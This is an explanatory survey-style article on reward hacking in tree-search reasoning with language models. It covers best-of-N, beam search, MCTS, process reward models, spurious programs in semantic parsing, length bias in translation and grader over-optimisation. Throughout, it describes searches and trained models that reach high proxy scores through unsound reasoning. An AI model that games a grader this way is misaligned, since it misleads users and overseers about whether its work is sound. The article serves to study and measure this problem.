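# Reward hacking in tree-search reasoning with language models

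## How language models search for a line of reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Given a mathematics problem, it can write out its working before it states an answer. Because the draws are random, the working varies between attempts, and some attempts succeed where others fail. Search methods use this variation by collecting many attempts, or beginnings of attempts, scoring them, and keeping those with the best scores. Researchers call the score a reward. It is a proxy for sound reasoning that leads to the correct answer, which is harder to measure. Reward hacking occurs when the search finds working that scores well but is wrong, or is right only by accident.

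People accept the risk because search often improves results. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model given extra computation at answer time could outperform one about 14 times its size, at least on problems where the small model already had some success. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that tree search typically improves results in mathematics and programming by 10 to 40 percent over a single attempt.

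### Steps, paths and trees

In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) describe a reasoning step as a "coherent and self-contained unit of thought". The designer chooses how long a step is, from one token to a paragraph; in mathematics it is usually one deduction or one calculation. A reasoning path is the sequence of steps from the problem to a final answer. Since the model can continue any unfinished path in several ways, the paths together form a tree. An example problem is to find the cost of paving the whole of a square garden with sides of 4 metres, at 3 euros per square metre.

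```
Problem
 ├─ A  The area is 4 × 4 = 16 square metres.
 │   └─ 16 × 3 = 48.                             Answer: 48
 ├─ B  The sides add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16,
 │     so there are 16 square metres to pave.
 │   └─ 16 × 3 = 48.                             Answer: 48
 └─ C  A diagonal makes two equal triangles,
       each of ½ × 4 × 4 = 8 square metres.
     ├─ Together they make 16, and 16 × 3 = 48.  Answer: 48
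     └─ 8 × 3 = 24.                              Answer: 24
```

The problem is the root of the tree, each step is a node, and each final answer is a leaf. Three of the tree's four complete paths end in the correct answer, 48. The path through B is a false positive. It wrongly uses the garden's perimeter as its area, but the two happen to be the same number for a square with sides of 4.

### Three ways to search

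In best-of-N, which needs no tree, the model writes N complete paths and the program returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) writes the rule as choosing the index i that maximises r̂(x, yᵢ), where x is the problem, yᵢ is the i-th path and r̂ is the scorer. Snell and colleagues used a weighted version, which adds up the scores of all paths that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In the garden example, the weighted version would add up the scores of A, B and the better half of C, which all reach the right answer, 48. B contains a mistake, but its score still counts towards 48, so the mistake does no harm to a user who wants only the number.

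Beam search scores paths while they are still unfinished. In the version that Snell and colleagues ran, the model writes N candidate first steps, a scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best N/M. The model then writes M possible next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and the cycle repeats until the paths are complete or 40 rounds have passed. With N = 16 and M = 4, four partial paths survive each round. The program uses no more computation on beginnings that look bad, but it can't return to a discarded beginning, even if the scorer was wrong to rate it low. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how severe this problem can be when the beam ranks partial paths by the model's own probabilities. In the worst case it constructs, the number of samples needed per step grows with the inverse square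 of the right token's probability, so halving that probability means the model needs about four times as many samples to keep the correct path.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from game-playing programs, and it can return to a neglected branch. It estimates how good a partial path is by repeatedly trying it out. Each cycle has four phases, which *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes for language models.

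1. Select. Starting at the root, the program walks down the existing tree, choosing at each node the step with the highest value of a selection formula.
2. Expand. At the edge of the tree, the model writes one or more new steps, which become new nodes.
3. Roll out. From a new node the model carries on to a final answer, and the program scores the result. One such trial continuation is a rollout.
4. Pass the result back. The program updates the average result and the visit count of every step on the way from the new node up to the root.

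The selection formula dates from 2006, when Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the form that language-model researchers use, the program picks the step a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here s is the current node and a is a possible next step. Q(s, a) is the average result so far of rollouts that took step a from s. N(s) counts the visits to the node, N(s, a) counts those that took step a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand term favours steps that have done well, and the right-hand term is a bonus that is larger the less often a step has been tried. The constant c sets the weight of this bonus.

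This example of the balance uses invented numbers. Suppose a rollout scores 1 if it ends in 48 and 0 otherwise, and c is 1. After twelve rollouts, the search has tried A and B five times each, always with success, and C twice, with one success. A and B each have a total of 1 + 0.70 = 1.70, and C has 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search continues with A and B. After two more rollouts through each, their bonuses have shrunk and their totals are 1.63. C has not been tried again, and its total has risen to 1.68, so the search returns to it.

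Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that under this rule, for problems of limited length, the chance of settling on a wrong first move falls to zero as the number of rollouts grows. In that theorem, "wrong" means wrong according to the reward. A and B earn identical rewards here, so no number of rollouts will separate them. The number used in practice is small anyway. Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey lists 16 to 128 rollouts and trees 8 to 20 steps deep as typical for mathematics and logic.

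In lookahead search, a hybrid method, Snell and colleagues let the model run up to k steps past each candidate in a beam, then judged the candidate by the score at that later point. They describe this as a special case of MCTS without the random exploration, which they considered less useful once a trained scorer is available. Lookahead search uses N × (k + 1) samples, while plain beam search uses N.

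### What the score measures

An outcome reward depends only on the end of the path. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) writes it as R = r(s_T), where s_T is the final state. Checking whether the answer is 48 is an outcome reward, and so is running a finished program on test cases. A process reward scores each step. In the same notation, it is R = Σ r(s_t, a_t), where a_t is a step and s_t is the working before it. A trained model that scores steps is called a process reward model, or PRM.

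Instead of adding up the step scores, some researchers multiply them or take the lowest, and Snell and colleagues got their best results by using only the last step's score. If every step score is positive, needless steps raise the sum, whereas taking the lowest score means that one bad step anywhere gives the whole line of reasoning a low score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained against reward models often insert correct but needless steps, or write very few steps, without getting more answers right.

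A PRM scores the steps, so it could give path B a low score for adding up four sides to find an area. Whether it does depends on what it learned to predict. Some PRMs predict whether a step is correct, while others predict how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step. The PRM of Snell and colleagues is of the second kind, because they took its training labels from rollouts. Besta and colleagues would call it a value model, since they reserve "reward model" for a scorer of individual steps. A perfectly accurate value model would give path B a high score, because B does lead to 48.

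All these scores are proxy rewards, which are measurable quantities that a search or a training run maximises in place of the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that proxy rewards are usually based on human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks. It defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

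### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward without achieving what it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally defined when it is possible. A policy π is a possibly random rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions, with averages J₁ and J₂, are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises one average and lowers the other. Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms that all matter equally. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such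 reversal exists. They proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. For finite sets of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist. The definition requires only that a reversal exist somewhere in the set, and they warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

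In the garden example, the proxy can rank two models wrongly even though it never ranks an unsound path above a sound one. Let the true reward be 1 for a sound path and 0 for any other, and let the proxy be 1 for the answer 48 and 0 for any other. A sound path always ends in 48, so at worst the proxy ties the unsound path B with the sound path A. But a language model samples its paths at random, so its reward is an average over them. Suppose one model always writes B, while another writes A half the time and ends at 24 the other half. The first model has the higher average proxy reward (1 versus 0.5) but the lower average true reward (0 versus 0.5). The two reward functions are therefore a hackable pair under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, and a training process that follows the proxy would move from the better reasoner to the worse one.

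Over-optimisation is the stage at which pushing the proxy higher makes the true result worse. Skalse and colleagues draw two curves to show how this typically happens. The proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Later researchers fitted numerical laws to this pattern. A search can also hack its reward without over-optimisation, for example by returning B on the first try.

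More searching makes the problem worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* points out that a scorer may be accurate only on typical paths, while best-of-N picks out extremes. If one path in a thousand is wrong yet scores above every correct path, then with the same scorer, best-of-10 returns such a path about 1 percent of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent of the time.

### When the answer is known and when it is not

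Discussions of reward hacking in reasoning often conflate two situations with different dangers. In one, the correct answer is already known. This is normally the case when researchers use search to produce training data. They take problems with published answers, let the model search, keep the paths that reach the right answer, and train a model on them. If the published answer is right, this check removes every path with a wrong answer, but it still lets path B through. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a related conjecture that models learning by trial and error from a final-answer check may guess an answer and test whether it fits, because this is better than giving up and the reward doesn't distinguish a guessed success from a derived one. The damage also lasts longer than in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues stress in both surveys that a reward that guides one search leaves the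 model unchanged, while a reward used in training changes the model for every later problem. A model trained on path B may learn to find a shape's area by computing its perimeter.

Such paths occur even before any search has favoured them. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) read 105 paths with correct final answers that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had written for grade-school problems. They judged 96 sound and 6 unsound; the other 3 belonged to a problem whose published answer was wrong. On problems that the model solved in at least three quarters of its attempts, all 30 paths were sound. On problems that it solved less than a quarter of the time, 4 of 42 were unsound, excluding the faulty problem. The sample is small and the problems are easy, but the trend makes sense, because when sound solutions are rare, lucky ones make up a larger share of the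 paths with correct answers.

In the other situation, a user asks a question and nobody has the answer, so the program cannot check for 48 and has to rely on a scorer or a vote. A false positive matters less to a user who only needs the number. The serious danger is that the scorer rates the path to 24 above the paths to 48. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) defines reward hacking in this sense, as a high score for an incorrect reasoning path during a search.

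Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled path has the correct answer, separately from the ability to pick out that path. On competition-style mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the same small model's coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They then chose answers by majority vote, by a reward model, and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent of problems answered correctly. A correct path was nearly always among the samples, but the program returned a wrong answer more than half the time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves more generally that additional samples make a good candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. It adds that a checker of finished answers may not help in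 choosing between unfinished paths, which beam search has to do at every step.

Programming falls somewhere in between, because a program can run tests on a candidate solution without having a correct one to compare it with. But tests miss some errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work by Stroebl and co-workers showing that wrong programs that pass the tests limit what repeated attempts can achieve. If 10 percent of attempts are correct and pass, and another 5 percent are wrong but pass, the first program to pass has a two-in-three chance of being correct, however many attempts it took. Formal proofs are an exception because a proof checker verifies every step, so a proof that passes is sound.

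### Three meanings of a reliable path

Papers on search often claim to make reasoning more "reliable", a word with at least three meanings. A path may be reliable because each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A partial path may be reliable because the model usually reaches the correct answer when it continues from there. Or a path may be reliable because its method still works when the numbers in the problem change. To distinguish these meanings, suppose the tree has another branch, D: "For a side of 4, multiplying 4 × 4 gives the same number as adding 4 + 4 + 4 + 4, so the area in square metres is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16." Suppose also that the model leaves out the second triangle seven times out of ten when it continues from C.

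| First step | Is the step sound? | Do rollouts usually reach 48? | Does the method work for sides of 5 metres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: multiply the sides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: add the sides, call it an area | No | Yes | No (gives 60 euros; the cost is 75) |
| C: two triangles | Yes | No | Yes |
| D: add the sides, with a reason that holds for 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

B and D do the same calculation and fail on the same new problem, but D contains no error. D's justification is true for a side length of 4 and no other positive length. The geometry in C is as good as in A, but a search guided by rollouts will abandon C.

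The success of rollouts is the easiest of the three to measure, since it requires only a model and a way to check answers. MCTS averages it, and a value model predicts it. It depends on the model as much as on the path. Snell and colleagues note that their PRM estimates future success for the particular model that generated the rollouts. If a stronger model that never omits the second triangle continued from C, C's score would rise to match A's, even though the step itself was unchanged. Testing whether a method still works with new numbers requires a second version of the problem with its own answer, which none of these searches has while it works on a single problem.

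## Earlier search failures in question answering and translation, 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers in question answering and translation found this kind of failure in models much smaller than today's. Question-answering systems that learned only from right answers repeatedly reached them by wrong methods. Translation systems that looked for the most probable output gave worse translations when they searched harder.

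### Programs that are right by accident

A semantic parser turns a question into a small program that is run on a table to get the answer. Writing the correct program for each training question takes an expert, but almost anyone can supply the answer, so researchers often trained parsers from answers alone. For each question, the parser searched for programs whose output matched the known answer, and training then made those programs more probable. This match is an outcome reward, and its false positives are spurious programs, which give the right answer without expressing the question's meaning.

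Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, use the question "what nation scored the most points" and a table with these entries:

| Row | Nation | Name | Games | Points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | England | Karen Andrew | 5 | 44 | 8.8 |
| 2 | England | Daniella Waterman | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 | France | Christelle Le Duff | 5 | 33 | 6.6 |
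| 4 | England | Charlotte Barras | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | Wales | Naomi Thomas | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The program they count as correct finds the row with the most points and returns its nation, England. Looking up Karen Andrew by name or taking row 1 also gives England. Running such programs on altered data can separate them. The first alteration below swaps Andrew's and Le Duff's rows, and the second swaps their points and points per game. The last program does not appear in the paper.

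| Return the nation of ... | Original | Rows exchanged | Points exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| the player with the most points | England | England | France |
| Karen Andrew | England | England | England |
| the player in row 1 | England | France | England |
| the player with the most points per game | England | England | France |

Exchanging rows exposes only the row-1 program. Misra and colleagues suggest swapping the first two rows, but that swap would not expose it because both players are English. Exchanging points exposes both the row-1 program and the lookup by name. The points-per-game program passes both tests because everyone played five games.

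The question could also be about each nation's total points. England wins on that reading too, with 114 points, but it still wins after the exchange of points, by 103 to 44. Which programs are spurious therefore depends on which reading the questioner meant, and the answer "England" is correct on both.

Most programs that give the right answer can be wrong because there are far more programs than answers. If three in five rows of a table list England, a program that picks a row for an irrelevant reason has three chances in five of returning England. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied questions about Wikipedia tables and found that the number of possible programs grows much faster with program size than the number of distinct outputs. Up to their size limit, about 25,000 programs per question gave the right answer. Some of these were correct, since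 the same calculation can be written in many ways. In a subset of questions with hand-written solutions, an average of about 3,000 programs per question were correct. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, studied instructions for moving people and objects around a scene and found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right result, almost all of them wrong.

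### How an early find takes over

Spurious programs do more damage when the model trains on the programs its search finds and the search ranks programs by the model's scores. Misra and colleagues describe how, if the search finds a spurious program in the first round, training raises that program's score but not the score of a correct program the search missed. The search is then more likely to find the same spurious program in the next round.

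Short programs have a head start. If an untrained parser chooses evenly among ten options at each step, a particular three-step program has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a five-step program 1 in 100,000. The training rule can then preserve the gap. In one standard rule, each rewarded program z receives a share of the update equal to

p(z) / Σ p(z′)

where p(z) is its current probability and the sum runs over all rewarded programs. A spurious program that is 100 times as probable as the correct one takes 99 percent of the update to the correct one's 1 percent, although both earned the same reward. Guu and colleagues raised each probability to a power β between 0 and 1 before computing the shares. With β = 0.5 the split becomes 91 to 9, and with β = 0 it is even. They also made the beam search choose a random continuation some of the time.

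Guu and colleagues argue that dividing credit equally among programs can work even when hundreds of spurious programs compete with a few correct ones. In their account, the spurious programs for different examples follow no common pattern, so their effects tend to cancel, while every correct program translates "yellow hat" in the same way. On the task with the most complex programs, their method reached the right final scene 46.2 percent of the time, against 32.5 percent for the standard method. On the same task, widening an ordinary beam from 32 to 128 programs lowered accuracy from 20.1 to 13.9 percent, though it helped on the two other tasks.

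The wrong methods carried over to new inputs. One training instruction identified two men by their shirts and hats, but the standard training method assigned a probability of 0.887 to a single spurious program that moved person 2 to position 2. At test time, the resulting parser referred to people only by position.

Misra and colleagues countered the loop with evidence from outside the reward. They steered the search towards programs that shared words with the question, or that matched a word such as "most" with an operation such as taking the maximum. The top-scoring program was spurious for 23 of 100 training examples, down from 53, and accuracy on test questions rose from 43.7 to 49.7 percent.

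### Testing one program on several inputs

For each question, Pasupat and Liang automatically generated 30 altered tables by redrawing the cells within each column. They picked the five that would best separate the candidate programs and asked crowd workers for the answers. With correct answers computed from the hand-written solutions, this test removed 98.3 percent of spurious programs. The workers, however, made mistakes, read some questions differently, and sometimes faced nonsensical data, such as a death before a birth. Their answers eliminated every program for 11.3 percent of the questions and every correct program for a further 9 percent. On the remaining questions, they removed 92.1 percent of the spurious programs.

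Tests for accidental success matter most with yes-or-no questions, because a program unrelated to the question is right about half the time. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) trained a parser to judge whether a sentence is true of an image of coloured shapes. Each sentence in their data came with four images, so they rewarded a program only if it was right on all four, which cut the chance of accidental success from 1/2 to 1/16. When they rewarded success on a single image instead, accuracy was 58.2 percent, barely above the 55.3 percent from always answering "true", and the parser judged all four images correctly for only 11.2 percent of sentences. Their full system reached 85.7 percent accuracy and judged all four images correctly for 67.4 percent of sentences.

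The four-image test was not enough by itself. Even if only one in sixteen wrong programs passed, many would remain because there were so many to begin with. The one-in-sixteen figure also holds only if successes on different images are independent, and a program that always returns "true" passes whenever all four answers are "true". Training from scratch failed even with the stricter reward. Goldman and colleagues succeeded only after replacing words like "yellow" and "blue" with a general category, so that a program pattern had to work across many sentences to be rewarded.

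A later repair compared the programs produced for related sentences. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) gave extra reward to programs that treated a shared phrase, such as "yellow object above a black object", the same way in two related sentences. They also redesigned the programming language so that a phrase could keep the same translation across sentences. Most of the gain came from the new language, which raised the share of development sentences judged correctly on all four images from 64.8 to 73.6 percent. Adding the extra reward raised it to 75.9 percent.

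In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) used a majority vote that needed no new answers. They ran all the candidate programs for a sentence on about 80 images from other training examples, took the majority result for each image, and discarded programs that agreed with the majority on fewer than 80 percent of the images. In 30 examples they checked by hand, 99.5 percent of the programs this rule would discard were spurious, but it caught only 40 percent of the spurious ones. Requiring full agreement caught 82 percent but made the trained parser worse, perhaps because it discarded too many good programs early in training.

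A majority vote can also be wrong. For "There are 2 black blocks", the vote favoured "at least two" over "exactly two". Lee and colleagues count this as an error, whereas Goldman and colleagues had counted choosing "exactly two" as the error. A program that only checked whether any box contained an object also got a perfect score. Giving more weight to programs to which the parser assigned high probability lowered the share of test sentences judged correctly on all four images from 74.1 to 72.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause is the same feedback loop, in which spurious programs that have already gained probability get more votes.

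This work established that a search rewarded only for right answers can settle on wrong methods, and that training then spreads them to new problems. False positives in mathematical reasoning are the same kind of error, but the proportions don't carry over to language models. Many of these parsers started with random settings and had no tendency to try sensible programs first, whereas Brown and colleagues found few unsound paths among the correct-answer paths they read. The repairs are also harder to transfer. A computer can run the same program on a new table, but someone has to rewrite a reasoning path before testing it on new numbers.

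### Wider beams and worse translations

In machine translation, the score came from the model itself. A neural translation system writes one token at a time, as a language model does, until it produces an end-marker token. The probability of a translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and beam search keeps the partial translations with the highest products. A wider beam should find more probable translations, which researchers expected to be better.

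Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how beam width affects translation quality in eight language pairs. In almost every pair, quality fell once the beam passed a certain width, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. That width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

Translations get shorter because the model multiplies token probabilities, each below 1, so every added token lowers the product. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation scores higher. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, describe the empty translation's probability as a budget that the model has to set before it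 writes anything, since no translation less probable than the empty one can rank first. In their example, a sentence about British rowers, the correct translation had become less probable than the empty one by the third step. But the empty translation ranked only 622nd at the first step, so any ordinary beam would have discarded it immediately.

Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, found that a wider beam reaches the end marker earlier because it keeps more candidates, and that shorter finished candidates tend to score higher. These two effects reinforce each other.

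Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with an exact search that found the model's single most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.3 with a beam of 10 and 2.1 with exact search. The beam had missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences, and these misses had kept the output usable. A stronger model still gave its highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8 percent of sentences.

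The result is unusually clear evidence of over-optimisation because the search changed while the model and the score stayed the same. It also shows that a narrow beam can help by discarding bad candidates, whereas in the case that He and colleagues analysed, the beam discards the right one.

### Correcting for length

Length normalisation divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, m:

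score = log P / m

This compares translations by their average token. In the example above, the good translation scores log 0.7, or −0.36, while the empty one, which consists of the end marker alone, scores log 0.001, or −6.9. An alternative, the word reward, adds a constant γ for each token, giving log P + γm. Murray and Chiang compared both with the uncorrected score on translation from Russian to English:

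| BLEU | Beam of 10 | Beam of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.9 | 3.7 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 25.7 |

With no correction and a beam of 1,000, 37.3 percent of the outputs were empty. Both corrections prevented this collapse, but neither fully stopped quality from declining as the beam widened. Koehn and Knowles also found that quality fell at large widths despite normalisation, and in Yang and colleagues' Chinese-to-English experiments, normalised translations were only about 89 percent as long as the human ones. Stahlberg and Byrne combined normalisation with exact search on the 48.3 percent of their sentences for which this was feasible. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 from ordinary search with a beam of 10. They concluded that normalisation corrects the length but not the model, although a gap of 0.6 points is weak evidence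 that a large fault remains.

Each correction creates its own incentive to add certain tokens. With length normalisation, a token raises the score whenever its probability is above the geometric mean of the tokens so far, so predictable padding can improve the score. This weakness matters for present-day confidence scores built on the same average. With a word reward, any token whose probability exceeds e^(−γ) raises the score. This threshold is about 0.49 at the γ that Murray and Chiang obtained by tuning for a beam of 10. The best γ varied with the language pair and the beam width.

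The same arithmetic applies to reasoning when a search multiplies step scores. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give 0.60, while three steps scored 0.85 each give 0.61, so the search prefers the shorter path even though each of its steps scored lower. The translation results don't show how often this happens in reasoning, since many reasoning searches use other scores. This bias is also harder to correct in reasoning, because it is much harder to estimate a solution's length from a mathematics problem than a translation's length from its source sentence.

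Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the problem was largely the search for the single most probable output. When they drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from their own models, between 2.8 and 33.3 percent of test sentences, depending on the language pair, had at least one empty translation. Those sentences had only 1.2 empty translations on average. The most probable output can still be very rare when the probability is spread over thousands of alternatives.

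One proposed alternative to beam search samples 30 translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to the whole sample. An empty translation resembles almost none of the others, so it isn't chosen. On METEOR, a measure of overlap with human translations, the method scored 26.0 to beam search's 24.3 on test sentences for languages with little training data, but 34.4 to beam search's 37.1 between English and German. If "similar" means having the same final answer, the method becomes the majority vote used in reasoning. Such a vote avoids rare, odd answers with high scores, but it also misses a correct answer that few of the samples reach.

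## Learned graders and the measurement of over-optimisation, from 2021

The translation systems ranked outputs by their own probabilities. For mathematics, researchers began to train a second model, a grader, to score the first model's outputs. This made best-of-N far more useful, but the search could now also find wrong outputs that the grader mistakenly scored highly.

### A grader trained on right answers

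Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps. They briefly trained a language model on worked solutions and had it write 100 new solutions to each training problem. A program labelled a solution correct only if it ended in the published answer. A separate language model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They then used these estimates as the scores for best-of-100 on new problems. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once.

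This labelling treats path B in the garden example as correct, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that such false positives occur. Their grader made an estimate after every token. A version that judged only finished solutions learned faster at first but ended up worse, perhaps because it memorised answers instead of judging the reasoning. A small grader worked well with a large solution-writer, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that graders often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

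Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point the search was increasingly likely to find wrong solutions that the grader rated highly. They got better results by taking a majority vote on the final answer among the top-ranked solutions. The best number to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200 samples. Voting helps when the wrong solutions near the top give different answers.

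### Right answers and sound steps

Final-answer accuracy doesn't measure how many of the chosen paths are false positives. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured this on GSM8K by having people check the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers from each of their main models. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version imitated human-written solutions. The other started with only five worked examples and, over several rounds, wrote 96 solutions per problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. They also trained two graders, one on final answers and one on human judgements of where each solution first went wrong.

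| Model trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answer | Unsound, among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

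The two training methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on right answers left many more false positives. In one false positive, the model correctly found that a man who changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings uses six a day, then wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled six to get the two-day total. The percentages in the last column are rough. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 if a step counted as wrong only when both raters marked it wrong, and 31.7 if one rater were enough. The gap between 4.4 and 3.5 percent is therefore too small to be meaningful.

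The outcome-trained grader cut false positives almost as much as the step-trained one, although its training labels contained no information about steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with labels based on final answers, the kind it was trained on, only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where unsound steps more often lead to the desired result. The table questions in the previous section, with their thousands of spurious programs, are an example.

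In early experiments relevant to tree search, they found that final-answer errors rose by one to two percentage points when the grader chose each step as the model wrote it, instead of ranking whole solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more human labels, 800,000 on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and grade solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection. Their process reward model (PRM) estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these estimates to score the solution. With 1,860 samples for each of 500 test problems, selecting solutions with the PRM solved 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome-trained grader and 69.6 percent for majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples.

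However, the two graders had different training data. The outcome-trained grader was trained on about ten times as many solutions, but the PRM's were a more useful selection. Lightman and colleagues had mainly shown their labellers solutions that the current PRM scored highly despite their wrong answers. Such solutions cause over-optimisation. In smaller experiments, where the large PRM replaced the human labellers, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

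Another of the small experiments kept the solutions fixed and varied only the labels. Step labels produced the best grader, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then whole-solution labels based on the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two to false positives that the large PRM can reject but an answer check can't. All these comparisons count correct final answers, so the 78.2 percent may include some unsound solutions.

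Human step labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts how later researchers derived labels from rollouts instead.

### A worked example of the rise and fall

A simple calculation shows how a grader can help at first and then do harm. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's samples for a problem are sound, and that 1 percent are wrong but score above every sound one. The other 79 percent are wrong and score lowest. Best-of-N returns a sound path if the samples include at least one sound path and no high-scoring wrong one. The chance of drawing no high-scoring wrong path is 0.99^N. This includes the case in which all N samples are low-scoring, which has probability 0.79^N, so

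P(sound) = 0.99^N − 0.79^N

| N | Sound path chosen | High-scoring wrong path chosen | Low-scoring wrong path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| 14 | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The chosen path is most likely to be sound at N = 14. Beyond that, its average score keeps rising while the chance that it is sound falls. At N = 1,000, the samples contain about 200 sound paths, but the program almost never returns one.

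The chance of choosing a sound path falls only if some wrong paths score at the very top of the range. Without them, the chance is 1 − 0.8^N, which always rises with N. The samples must also be independent, so that a one-in-a-hundred path eventually turns up, and the program must return the single best-scoring path. The accuracy of a majority vote over all the samples would not fall in this way if the sound paths share one answer and no wrong answer is as common.

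A small change to the scores can reverse the decline at large N. If one sound path in forty, or 0.5 percent of all samples, outscores even the high-scoring wrong paths, the chance of a sound choice is 81 percent at N = 10, 61 percent at N = 100 and 99 percent at N = 1,000. A decline over the tested range therefore may not continue beyond it.

Accuracy averaged over many problems falls more gently. If one problem in ten is like the original example and the other nine have no high-scoring wrong paths, average accuracy peaks at about 97 percent near N = 25 and is 90 percent at N = 1,000. This may be why published curves rarely collapse.

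Real scores don't come in three tidy groups. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out the case in which correct and wrong answers each have scores that follow a bell curve. Correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. Going from one sample to two helps if μ_c is greater than μ_w. For very large N, the group with the larger standard deviation wins, because its extremes are further out. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

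N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

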